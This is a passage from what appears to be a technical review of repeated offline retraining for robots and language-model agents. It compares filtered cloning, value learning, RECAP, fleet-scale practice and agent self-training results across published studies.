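Additional human demonstrations helped much more than the robot's own successes. On the tape task, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded 44% of the time. Adding 320 of the robot's successes raised this to 46%, while adding 30 more demonstrations raised it to 80%. This is probably because a robot's successes come mostly from situations it already handles. Mirchandani and colleagues also started with 50 demonstrations and added 50 successes collected with the tape outside its usual area. The success rate rose from 80% to 90% for the usual positions and from 13% to 23% for the new ones. Demonstrations that began where the robot had failed helped more than demonstrations from random positions, but the robot's own successes near those starting points helped no more than its other successes.

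The researchers' search for a suitable real task shows how much the loop depends on its outcome labels. They first tried folding socks, but a classifier trained on about 900 labelled attempts misjudged roughly 15% of cases. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook because success was easy to detect. However, the success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts in a day, probably because handling had bent the mitt out of shape, and recovered after the mitt was left alone for some hours. An engineer who retrained the policy that day could have mistaken the mitt's condition for a fault in the new policy. The researchers therefore used rigid objects for their main experiments.

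Mirchandani and colleagues also tried to learn from failures. They used implicit diffusion Q-learning (IDQL), which trains a critic by implicit Q-learning and has the robot take whichever of several sampled actions the critic rates highest. After one round, IDQL trained on successes and failures did no better than filtered cloning. They suspected that the critic had too little data to learn from camera images.

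They worked on one task at a time and without large-scale pretraining, so their results might not carry over to bigger models.

### Value learning over many rounds

Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues tested value learning for longer, on six simulated tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, fitting a square nut, stacking, threading, and turning a pen with a robot hand. For each task, they used just enough demonstrations to reach a starting success rate of 30–65%. They then ran 10 to 20 rounds of 200 rollouts, or 2,000 to 4,000 in total, and repeated each experiment three times.

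Dong and colleagues compared cloning, filtered cloning and value learning, using the same type of noise-correcting policy network, a diffusion policy, for all three. For value learning, they trained the critic by implicit Q-learning on all the data, and the robot took the best of 64 sampled actions. Plain cloning did worst, as expected, since it copies failures. Filtered cloning improved at first but often stopped improving early. Value learning kept improving for longer and, together with the added noise described below, performed up to twice as well as earlier methods. Its lead grew when they ran extra rounds on the nut and stacking tasks.

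Value learning's results also improved markedly with larger batches in all but one task, while cloning and filtered cloning gained little. The experiments compared batches of 50, 100 and 200 rollouts per round (100, 200 and 300 for the pen task).

Its successful rollouts covered a wider range of gripper positions on the two tasks that Dong and colleagues mapped, even though taking the best of 64 actions is a highly selective rule. The policy network still imitates every stored rollout, so its proposals can stay varied, which may explain the wider coverage. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy succeeds from more starting positions, which would produce more varied successes even if it handled each position in only one way. The maps do not distinguish between these explanations.

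The results depended heavily on how the policy used the critic. Dong and colleagues compared best-of-64 sampling with advantage-weighted regression, which trains the network to favor actions the critic rates highly. The weighted policies started out better on nearly every task but had improved on none by the last round. Dong and colleagues suggest that the weighting becomes harmful when new, varied data shift the mix of actions. The tandem results point to another advantage of sampling. All 64 candidates come from a policy that imitates the data, so the robot is less likely to pick an overrated action that rarely appears in the recordings.

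Sampling needs a policy that can propose different actions. With a simpler Gaussian policy, whose proposals cluster around one average action, best-of-64 sampling beat advantage weighting but fell well short of the diffusion policy. Dong and colleagues argue that this lack of variety matters less in fully online learning, where the policy keeps changing and so produces new actions. In a retraining loop, the variety in each batch has to come from one frozen policy.

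Dong and colleagues also added a little random noise to the robot's actions during collection. The noise was correlated over time, so the arm drifted slightly in one direction for several steps instead of jittering. This improved performance at every batch size, helping most on the pen task, and barely changed the success rate of the policy collecting the data. However, it did not make value learning benefit more from larger batches. They think the noise broadens the data in the same way that more rollouts would.

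The final experiment used a real arm on the tape task, with five initial demonstrations and three rounds of 30 rollouts. Value learning raised the starting policy's success rate by 30%, while filtered cloning did not improve it. The third method, which did worst, used a critic to choose among the original policy's proposals but never retrained that policy on the new rollouts. This is encouraging evidence for value learning, but it comes from a single task and 90 rollouts.

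Dong and colleagues list some limits of their work. Their tasks all have continuous actions, and the results may not transfer to agents that choose from a fixed list. Some deployments cannot tolerate added noise. Every policy succeeded some of the time from the start, so the experiments do not show how to improve one that always fails.

### Failures, or selection at run time?

Value learning outperformed filtered cloning, but the comparison doesn't show whether using the failures caused the gain, because the methods differed in several ways. Under value learning, the critic learned from failures, the policy network imitated failures as well as successes, and the robot chose among 64 proposals.

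A critic trained on failures is not enough, since the policies trained with advantage weighting had one and did not improve. Other methods of training the critic's preferences into the policy might work, as Dong and colleagues tested only one. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared advantage weighting with a method that adjusts the policy directly towards higher Q-values while also imitating the data. The direct method was at least as good in 15 of 16 settings, and it was often better than sampling too. Those experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show how the direct method would perform over many rounds.

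Selection is not always enough either. On the real tape task, it did worst when the policy never learned from new rollouts, but that policy was trained on only five demonstrations, so it may have proposed few good actions. Run-time correction did much better with a large pretrained policy in *Back on Track* (2026). A monitor detected likely failures and a world model helped plan a way around them, while the policy stayed unchanged. The average success rate was 80.9%, compared with 78.2% for filtered cloning and 79.8% for the two combined. With a good enough starting policy, correcting actions at run time can match retraining on successes.

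The IDQL result from Mirchandani and colleagues is hard to attribute to poor choices of policy network and extraction method, which is how Dong and colleagues explain the limited benefits of value learning in earlier work. IDQL already used a diffusion policy and chose the best of several sampled actions, which is essentially Dong and colleagues' method run for one round. The number of rounds and the amount of data are more plausible reasons for the difference between the two studies' results, but neither study tested them on the same task with everything else equal.

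Separating the effects of failures and selection would take four versions of the method, each trained on the same stored rollouts:

| Policy imitates | Critic learns from | Robot takes | What this version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | No critic | One sampled action | Baseline (filtered cloning) |
| Successes | Successes | Best of 64 | Selection |
| Successes | Successes and failures | Best of 64 | Failures in the critic's data |
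| Successes and failures | Successes and failures | Best of 64 | Failures in the policy's data |

Both critics should learn from the same number of rollouts, so that the one trained on failures does not perform better just because it has more data. The most informative comparison is between the two versions whose policies imitate only successes and whose robots take the best of 64 actions, because they differ only in whether the critic has learned from failures.

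Failures probably matter here, because a critic trained only on successes with the discount factor of 0.99 that Dong and colleagues used would rank actions by speed alone. It would therefore favour the fast, unreliable grasp of the earlier example, and selecting the best of 64 actions would make the robot faster but no more reliable. Failures and selection may therefore work together, since failures would improve the ranking that selection uses. The size of the effect is much less certain. Adding failures to the value function's data raised success by only two percentage points in the navigation study by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, but that study did not use best-of-64 selection or repeated rounds.

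An engineer would need to run this test twice, once training all four versions on one shared batch to see the immediate effect of each change, and once running each version as its own loop to see whether the changes also lead to better data. Better data could matter more after ten rounds than any advantage in the first.

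## Does repeated retraining improve real robots?

Repeated offline learning has improved real robots, in a few cases enough for them to do useful work for hours at a time. But most published loops ran for only one or two rounds, and in many of them people stepped in to correct the robot. The evidence that practice helps is stronger than the evidence that it keeps helping over many rounds.

### How RECAP works

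The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in November 2025, and later teams have copied it or compared their own methods with it. Amin and colleagues used it to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Before the loop starts, the policy trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Pre-training includes the "good" and "bad" labels of advantage conditioning, so the policy learns to use them before it practises a particular task.

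After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues combine that label with the time taken:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The constant C_fail is large, so failed attempts get low values. As with the 60-second penalty in the example of the fast and careful grasps, the robot gains by working faster only if it doesn't fail more often as a result. A separate, smaller network learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction, using the returns of recorded attempts as its targets.

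People can take over when the robot goes wrong. Their corrective actions always get the "good" label, whatever the value function estimates, which assumes that an expert's corrections really are good. This rule can also keep the loop from confirming its own errors, because a person can introduce an action that the value function underrates. Amin and colleagues do not expect corrections to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the attempt, even experts vary in quality, and corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed.

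All the data stay in the pool, including the demonstrations and the failed attempts. In each round, the policy and the value function start again from their pre-trained checkpoints (saved copies of the networks) and train on the enlarged pool. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds, but they show no comparison and think that continuing from the latest version might also work. Because of the restart, one round can influence the next only through the data, so a harmful change to a network can still affect later rounds through the rollouts it caused.

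### Gains from one round to the next

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour. Compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, the final policy more than doubled throughput at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The espresso result came from a single round of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 that included corrections, so it is evidence that practice helps but doesn't show whether repeated rounds help further.

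The paper reports results by round for two tasks. One was folding T-shirts and shorts, with two rounds of 300 rollouts each on four robots and no human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round. The second round mainly made the robot faster, and throughput ended 50% higher than at the start. This is the paper's best evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts, although people still labelled the outcomes.

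Each round of box assembly added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second. The success rate rose both times, so the first retrained policy was probably more reliable but slower. Amin and colleagues think such a long task needs more data.

Another experiment tested whether the loop could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which the original policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 rollouts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this test used no corrections, but an appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes, so it is unclear whether autonomous practice alone removed the mistake.

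Unlike the box-assembling robot, a humanoid robot performed worse after two rounds of retraining. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a robot that takes bags of potato chips from a box, turns and places them on a shelf. They started with 81 demonstrations and, over two rounds, collected 116 autonomous rollouts, 75 of which failed. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% after the first round, then fell to 22% after the second.

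Anyone who stopped after one round would have wrongly judged the box robot a failure, based on its throughput, and the humanoid a success.

### Why did the humanoid get worse?

Some of the humanoid's decline may be chance. Each success rate comes from 50 tests, and the drop from 42% to 22% is at the edge of what chance could plausibly produce. The final policy's 22% is not clearly different from the original 32%.

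Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that repeated retraining narrows the robot's behaviour. They argue that as the robot's own rollouts make up more of the training data, the demonstrations, which cover the widest range of successful behaviour, lose influence. The labels also depend more on what the latest policies happened to do. To check this, the researchers used the policy network's internal representation to compare the robot's joint positions with those in its training data. The retrained policies had moved away from the demonstrated positions but stayed within the range of the combined data.

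That fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that narrowing caused the failures, because a better policy would also move away from clumsy demonstrations. The demonstrations still made up 48% of the recorded time after both rounds, so other data had hardly swamped them.

The amount of data may have been a bigger problem. Each round added fewer than 60 rollouts on average, and the humanoid's balancing and turning made the camera views differ even between similar attempts. Sala Sisó and colleagues acknowledge that this makes advantage estimates noisier. A few wrong labels could seriously harm training on such a small dataset.

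The reward may have contributed too. Sala Sisó and colleagues set the failure penalty to 80 steps. If those are steps of the robot's control loop, which runs 25 times a second, failing adds a penalty of only about three seconds. Dropping a bag after 10 seconds would then score better than shelving it after 24. Successful attempts did get faster in both rounds, from 24.3 seconds to 22.4 and then 21.1. But the researchers describe failures as having clearly lower values than successes. That would not be true if the penalty were only three seconds, so it may work differently in their system.

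Sala Sisó and colleagues restarted from the original checkpoint in every round, as Amin and colleagues had, but this did not prevent the decline, whatever its cause.

### Adding online learning after the offline rounds

Two other systems follow offline training with a stage of online learning. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) first train a policy to imitate people. They then alternate between collecting rollouts and retraining offline on the growing dataset. They keep each update conservative and accept it only if it passes a check based on an offline estimate of the policy's performance. They expect most of the improvement to come from this offline stage, and finish with a short period of online learning, which is harder to run on real hardware, to address the rare failures that remain.

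For most of the tasks, an operator presses a key when the robot succeeds, and small penalties discourage slow or jerky movement. On average, a task used about 115 demonstrations, 566 rollouts in the offline stage and 434 in the online stage. The table shows success rates for some of the tasks, mostly from 50 tests each.

| Task | Cloning demonstrations | After offline stage | After online stage |
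|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| Unscrewing | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Removing an orange from a juicer | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Mean of all eight tasks | 67.8% | 91.8% | 100% |

The offline stage clearly produced much of the improvement. The gains were largest on long or contact-heavy tasks, where cloning did worst. But the table compares a policy trained on demonstrations alone with policies trained on hundreds of additional rollouts, so it doesn't separate the effect of better learning from that of more data. It also gives one figure for the whole offline stage, so readers can't tell whether the later rounds helped as much as the early ones. The online stage added more rollouts, and another offline round with the same amount of new data might have removed the remaining failures too. Even 50 successes out of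 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

*Learning While Deploying*, from May 2026, replaces rounds of retraining with continuous updates after the offline stage. Sixteen robots practise eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, using a shared policy that a central computer updates. In one eight-hour run, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the training system, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. If the new policy overrates an action, the training system can therefore receive evidence of the error within minutes rather than in the next round.

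The system also learns from an unusually large amount of failure. Before going online, it trains on 652.5 hours of stored data, about a third of which shows unsuccessful behaviour. Most of that third is "play", in which people deliberately explored how the tasks can go wrong. Only 39 hours come from policies that failed on their own. People can also correct the robots during online learning, but these corrections are rewarded according to the outcome of the attempt, like any other action, rather than assumed to be good.

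The researchers compared several methods, including HG-DAgger, in which people take over when necessary and the policy learns by imitating the corrections and the successful attempts. They also ran two rounds of RECAP. The scores below include partial credit for each stage of the long tasks, so they are not pure success rates.

| Method | Stored data | New robot data | Mean score, all tasks | Mean score, long tasks |
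|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations | 337 hours | None | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 337 hours | About 60 hours | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP, two rounds | 337 hours | About 120 hours | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, offline stage | 653 hours | None | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after online stage | 653 hours | About 60 hours | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The online stage improved performance substantially, especially on long tasks. But the comparison with RECAP isn't a fair test of continuous updates against rounds, because RECAP was trained without the 316 hours of stored rollouts and play. The results also don't show how much the stored failures helped, because no version was trained on the same data with the failures removed.

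Only one comparison held the data sources and the rest of the method fixed, and it tested the value function. *Learning While Deploying* uses a variant of implicit Q-learning that estimates the whole distribution of Q-values among the recorded actions in a state. It bootstraps from a high value in that distribution, or from a lower one when the estimates are uncertain. Replacing this with ordinary implicit Q-learning, which keeps a single number, lowered the final score on long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78. With the ordinary version, the online stage raised that score by 0.06 instead of 0.12.

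### How much practice is enough?

In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reported a much larger experiment, with up to 96 robots practising the same task. The training method is a refined form of filtered cloning. It imitates only successful attempts, and uses the failed ones to decide which successes to emphasise.

When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end. It then searches recordings of successful attempts for the ten moments with the most similar camera images and joint positions. The policy trains more often on what the successful robots did around those moments. For example, if a robot keeps knocking over the lid of a phone box, the policy gets extra practice on successful lid placements. This method doesn't need a value function.

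The starting policy had already learned from demonstrations and human corrections. After that, people only labelled outcomes, reset the scene and monitored safety. The researchers tested every policy 120 times on two robots not used in training. They also ran one round of RECAP from the same starting policy.

| Task | Starting policy | One round of RECAP | Fleet method, largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
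| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% (96 robots) |

RECAP did better than the starting policy on three tasks and worse on two. Only the gain in phone charging is too large to attribute to chance. RECAP also trained on far less data. For phone packaging, it used 458 new episodes and 978 earlier ones containing human corrections, while the 96 robots collected 9,834 episodes in a day.

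The new method did much worse with smaller fleets. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so fewer robots meant less data. Phone packaging started at 79.2% but fell to 50.8% after training with four robots and 70.8% with eight. It improved to 86.7% with 16 robots and 92.5% with 32. If each robot collected about as many episodes as in the largest fleet, four robots would have produced roughly 400, close to the 458 for RECAP, which reached 75.0%.

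The researchers suggest that small fleets had too few varied successes to match the failures. Another likely reason is that the fleet method left the original demonstrations and corrections out of its training data. The policy learned only from recent successes, and training on small batches of these can eliminate rare behaviours. RECAP kept the older data, which may be why it lost less.

The stage before fleet training shows the danger of narrow data even more clearly. The researchers used HG-DAgger to prepare the starting policies. When they ran it on a single robot, the success rate at assembling a stool on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. When they ran it on four robots, the success rate rose to 80.0%. They suspect that the single-robot policy had overfit to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A test on the training robot might not have revealed the drop.

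Large fleets also have a practical reason to avoid strict rounds. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, and the robots' attempts varied widely in length. The researchers estimated that waiting for one more episode from each robot before every update would have left the fleet with only a third as many episodes. But a loop that gathers hundreds of rollouts between updates would wait much less often.

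### Would imitation have done as well?

The fleet researchers ran a control that most of these comparisons lack, ordinary filtered cloning. With 16 robots packaging phones, they turned off the search for moments similar to the failures and trained on all the stored successes equally. The robots then succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% with the search. Their success rate without the search was 15 percentage points lower than when they started.

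This is unusually direct evidence that failures are useful on real robots. In both versions the policy imitated only successes, but the versions differed in whether failures influenced which successes were chosen. The failures were useful even without a value function, as long as there was some way to use them to identify the parts of the task that needed more practice.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers also varied how much of each successful attempt to include, how long to remember earlier failures and how often to send new policies to the robots. The five altered versions scored between 57.5% and 82.5%, and three ended below the starting policy. At this fleet size, practice helped only with some settings, which an engineer would have to find by trial and error.

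Amin and colleagues trained two other methods on the data from RECAP's final T-shirt experiment. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slow robot. PPO is a standard online algorithm that makes well-rated actions more likely while limiting each change to the policy. On this older data, it needed very tight limits to remain stable and did not perform well. Both methods struggled to improve on the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. The researchers did not clone the same rollouts without labels or weights.

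Amin and colleagues argue that the comparison slightly favours the other methods, because those methods got better data than they would have collected themselves. But the comparison may also favour RECAP, because it learned partly from the behaviour of its own earlier versions, and the tandem experiments showed that agents can learn less from data that another agent collected. The alternatives also started from a version of the model pre-trained without advantage labels. The result supports RECAP as a complete system, but it doesn't establish that advantage conditioning alone made the difference.

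Pre-training might also help explain why other teams have had less success with RECAP. In *Learning While Deploying*, RECAP scored no better overall than HG-DAgger, which had half as much new robot data but relied on human corrections. The policies in that study, and in the 96-robot and humanoid studies, had not learned the advantage labels during pre-training. A few hundred rollouts may be too few to teach a policy both what the labels mean and how to do the task better. None of these teams tested that explanation, and they also changed other parts of the method.

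Human corrections can greatly reduce how much a robot needs to practise. The fleet researchers also trained a single robot online to package phones, using a small network to adjust the frozen starting policy's movements. After about 40 episodes, with people in control roughly 40% of the time, the robot reached 85.0%, nearly the same as 16 robots practising without corrections.

### Did the robots' behaviour narrow?

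These studies mainly report success rates and speeds, which are poor measures of how many different ways a robot can do its task. Amin and colleagues consider their largely greedy exploration reasonable when the starting policy already acts sensibly, but they did not measure whether the policy's behaviour became less varied from round to round.

Lei and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against severe narrowing. A robot they had trained to pour nuts succeeded in 90% of tests when they replaced the nuts with water. The robots also succeeded 96% of the time on average when people dragged, pushed and pulled objects during the tasks. A policy limited to one exact sequence of movements could not have recovered so often. But these figures describe the final policies, so they do not show whether retraining made the robots more or less adaptable.

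In *Learning While Deploying*, the spread of the value estimates shrank during training, which the researchers interpret as growing confidence. But this spread measures the critic, which can also become more confident about a mistake.

The clearest loss of a behaviour happened in the humanoid study. Before retraining, the robot could put up to four bags on the shelf in a row. After either round of RECAP, it placed one bag and stopped. Sala Sisó and colleagues traced this to the value function, which gave its highest values when a bag reached the shelf. Turning back for the next bag lowered the value, so those movements were labelled "bad" and the policy stopped making them. The success rate for single bags rose after the first round, so it didn't reveal the problem. The researchers saw it only because they also let the robot keep working without resetting it.

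## What happens when language-model agents learn from their own attempts?

Language-model agents that operate phones, web browsers or programming tools can go through the same rounds of data collection and retraining as robots. The policy is a language model, often one that also reads images. The state is the user's instruction and what the agent has seen and done so far. An action is a short piece of text, such as a command to tap the screen at certain coordinates. The reward is usually 1 at the end if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

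Failures are often easier to collect than in robotics, because an agent can practise on many simulated phones at once. On live services, the usual reasons for offline learning still apply. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through on-screen interfaces, notes that a single step can take up to two seconds and that a mistaken deletion or purchase may be irreversible.

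A program or another model labels each attempt as a success or failure. The program inspects the phone or tests the code, while the model judges from the screen.

Much of the research on repeated self-training uses a simpler setting, in which a model answers one mathematics or programming question and a checker marks the answer. Those results may not fully apply to agents, because agents can take actions they can't undo, such as sending an email. A mistake in a calculation changes nothing outside the text, and the model can return to any earlier line and try again.

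### Learning values from phone attempts

In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small phone agent on general information searches and web shopping. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to judge the attempts. They then trained two value functions on both successes and failures. One predicted the chance of success from the instruction alone, and the other from the instruction and the current screen.

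During online learning, the first value function picked out informative attempts by subtracting the predicted chance of success from the outcome. A success scores 0.8 if its predicted chance was 20%, but only 0.1 if it was 90%. Failures never score above zero. The second value function then picked out the steps that seemed to bring success closer, and the policy imitated those.

When trained offline on about 1,500 stored attempts, DigiRL and filtered cloning both succeeded on 45.8% of the shopping tasks. Bai and colleagues then kept the total the same but let the agent collect about 1,000 of the attempts as it learned. DigiRL's success rate rose to 67.2% and filtered cloning's to 57.8%. This fits the tandem experiments, in which agents learned better from their own data. But websites also change, and a policy the researchers froze in early June gradually got worse over the following week,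 so fresh attempts may have helped partly because they were up to date.

In *WebRL* (2024), Qi and colleagues applied similar ideas to web browsing. They generated new tasks from the agent's failed attempts and trained a separate model to judge outcomes. On a set of website tasks, the success rate of an open model with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 47.3%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4-Turbo, a leading commercial model at the time.

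DigiRL's value functions could assess only the actions the agent had taken. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a Q-function, which can also score actions the agent had not taken. General-purpose vision-language models were a poor basis for one because, although they can describe a screen, they often fail to predict whether a tap will do anything. A Q-function built on such a model tends to give every action on a screen the same value, so every advantage is close to zero.

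The researchers therefore first trained the model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, then froze it and trained a small critic network on top of it by bootstrapping. To train the agent, they sampled 16 possible actions for each stored screen and had it imitate the one with the highest Q-value, if that action's advantage was positive. The robots of Dong and colleagues made this kind of choice at run time, but Digi-Q makes it during training, so the finished agent can act without the critic.

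The table shows success rates on test tasks. The offline methods used 1,008 stored attempts for the general tasks and 1,296 for shopping.

| Training method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Filtered cloning, offline | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, with online learning | 74.5% | 57.3% |

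Digi-Q performed about as well as an agent that could collect new data. As with robots, the results depended heavily on how the policy used the critic. A policy trained with the same critic by advantage-weighted regression completed only 19.4% of the shopping tasks, no better than the starting policy.

Bootstrapping also raised the success rate. A critic fitted directly to the recorded outcomes gave a rate of 37.5%, about 20 percentage points lower. Amin and colleagues had found direct fitting reliable for robots, but on phones, pop-ups and half-loaded pages can spoil a good attempt, so the outcome of one attempt may be a less reliable measure of the actions in it.

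Digi-Q went through only one round of offline learning. Bai and colleagues caution that repeated rounds would need a way to keep the critic accurate as the policy moves away from the original data.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An early study of mathematics problems showed that learning from a failed attempt depends heavily on locating the mistake. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, started with problems and solutions written by larger models. Fine-tuning a smaller model on its own correct solutions worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But solutions with correct final answers can contain irrelevant or wrong steps, and training on more of them sometimes stopped helping or made the model worse.

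The researchers then added incorrect solutions. Teaching the model to prefer whole correct solutions to whole incorrect ones gave little improvement as the data grew. They got better results by finding the "first pit", the first step from which the model could no longer be expected to reach the right answer, and teaching the model to avoid it. This helped about as much as having eight times as many problems. That figure doesn't count the computation needed to find the pits, which requires the model to finish each solution from many intermediate steps.

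Finding the equivalent step is harder on a phone, because someone has to restore the phone to its earlier state. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) restored it by replaying the recorded actions up to the agent's first recoverable error. Later errors are harder to interpret because the agent is already in the wrong place. A language model located most of the first errors, and 90.8% of the steps it flagged matched human labels.

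They used these moments to train a 4-billion-parameter model. At each moment, the model proposed several actions and a separate reward model scored them, but nobody carried the actions out. Every mixture in the table contained 2,400 training examples. The generic examples came from an existing dataset for training reward models for phone agents.

| Generic examples | Just before the error | Just after the error | Success from a clean start | Success after an error |
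|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 23.1% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 35% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 40% | 25% | 35% | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Training only on the aftermath of errors gave the best recovery but the worst performance from a clean start. Mixing in other data avoided most of this trade-off. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 65, so the largest gain in recovery is six extra tasks. The experiment gives some reason to include moments around errors, but it can't identify the best proportions.

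The reward model is a weak point. Lim and colleagues tested it on 72 pairs of possible actions following an error, and it picked the better action 44% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Some of the test's answers may be wrong, because it counted an action as better if at least two more of 12 other agents went on to succeed after it. Still, it is odd that training with this reward model improved recovery. Perhaps the agent's proposals included plainly bad actions that were easier to reject than those in the test, or the gain was partly luck.

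Other researchers are trying to learn more from complete attempts. In *SOLAR-RL*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training often treats each step separately and ignores whether the agent finished the task, so they add information about the whole attempt to the training signal. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) work with one unfiltered batch of attempts and no program to check success. They estimate how useful each action was and give the useful ones more weight, so the agent can learn from attempts that a filter would discard.

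### Easy tasks supply most of the successes

When one agent learns many tasks, filtered cloning also trains the next policy mainly on what the agent could already do. Suppose an agent tries each of two tasks eight times and succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. On average, the filter keeps 7.2 attempts at the easy task and 0.8 at the hard one. There is a 43% chance that it keeps no attempts at the hard task.

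Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) measured this imbalance in a model that answers mathematics questions about images, in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. The questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the correct answers that the model generated for its own training were to the easiest questions, and almost none were to the hardest. The imbalance grew over five rounds. By the end, answers to the hardest questions were less than half their original length and had become shorter than those at any other level.

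Making more attempts per question did not solve the problem. With 16 attempts instead of 4, the model scored 3.89 points higher after the first round but 0.39 points lower after the fifth. Guo and colleagues restarted training from the original model every round, so the imbalance must have carried over between rounds through the data.

With eight attempts per question, four methods raised the final average score from 41.0% to between 41.8% and 42.8%: limiting the number of answers kept per question, repeating the answers to hard questions, making extra attempts at those questions, and restarting the model partway through a correct solution. Repeating answers to hard questions did best in that comparison, but it can't help with a question that the model never answers correctly.

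This imbalance should also occur in agents and robots, because it requires only tasks of unequal difficulty and a filter that keeps successes. Bai and colleagues saw it in an agent that operated phones. Further attempts at tasks the agent had already mastered slowed its learning, so they favoured successes on hard tasks.

Tasks can also be too hard. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) compares question sets on which a model's initial success rate ranged from 6% to 78%. Test accuracy tended to decline over the rounds when the questions were too easy, and became unstable or collapsed when they were too hard. Starting with easier questions and moving to harder ones generally helped.

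A rising success rate can hide such a loss. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, called this "self-improvement reversal". As models were trained repeatedly on various problem-solving tasks, they got more answers right on the first try, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### Agents that got worse over three rounds

Agents can get worse at the tasks they practise. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of the same kind of offline loop used in the robot studies, on simulated household tasks and a crafting game.

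Two of the methods tested, SDPO and OEL, use *self-distillation*. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a summary of the whole attempt. Another copy, the student, learns to match the teacher's outputs without seeing the summary. The student then collects the next batch and becomes the next teacher. GRPO compares attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than average. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates on unfamiliar household tasks, which started at 57.0%.

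| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| GRPO, offline | 62.8% | 65.4% | 62.2% |
| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Both self-distillation methods were ahead of filtered cloning after one round but well behind it after three. Filtered cloning was more stable here, but in the crafting game the same model's success rate under filtered cloning fell from 66.0% to 58.7% between the first and third rounds.

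Jin and colleagues traced part of the decline to the teacher. They gave successive versions of a smaller model the same tasks and summaries, and the later versions used the summaries less effectively. Training the model to act without a summary had damaged its ability to use one, which made it a worse teacher for the next student.

ReSAIL trains mainly on the steps where the summary changes the teacher's output most, and balances the training between attempts. It also penalises the student for losing the teacher's way of using summaries. In tests on the smaller model with OEL, selecting steps this way, without the other changes, raised first-round success from 47.1% to 61.5%, but the gain disappeared by the third round. The penalty alone added little at first, but the model then improved each round and reached 53.9%. With all the changes, it reached 67.2%.

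The ranges that Jin and colleagues report come from sampling each trained model's outputs three times. They don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

### Tests, learned judges and majority votes

A faulty judge can cause a retraining loop to confirm its own errors. This is a particular danger for language models because they can easily produce wrong answers that are convincing. The risk depends heavily on whether the judge is a program, a separate model, or the model being trained.

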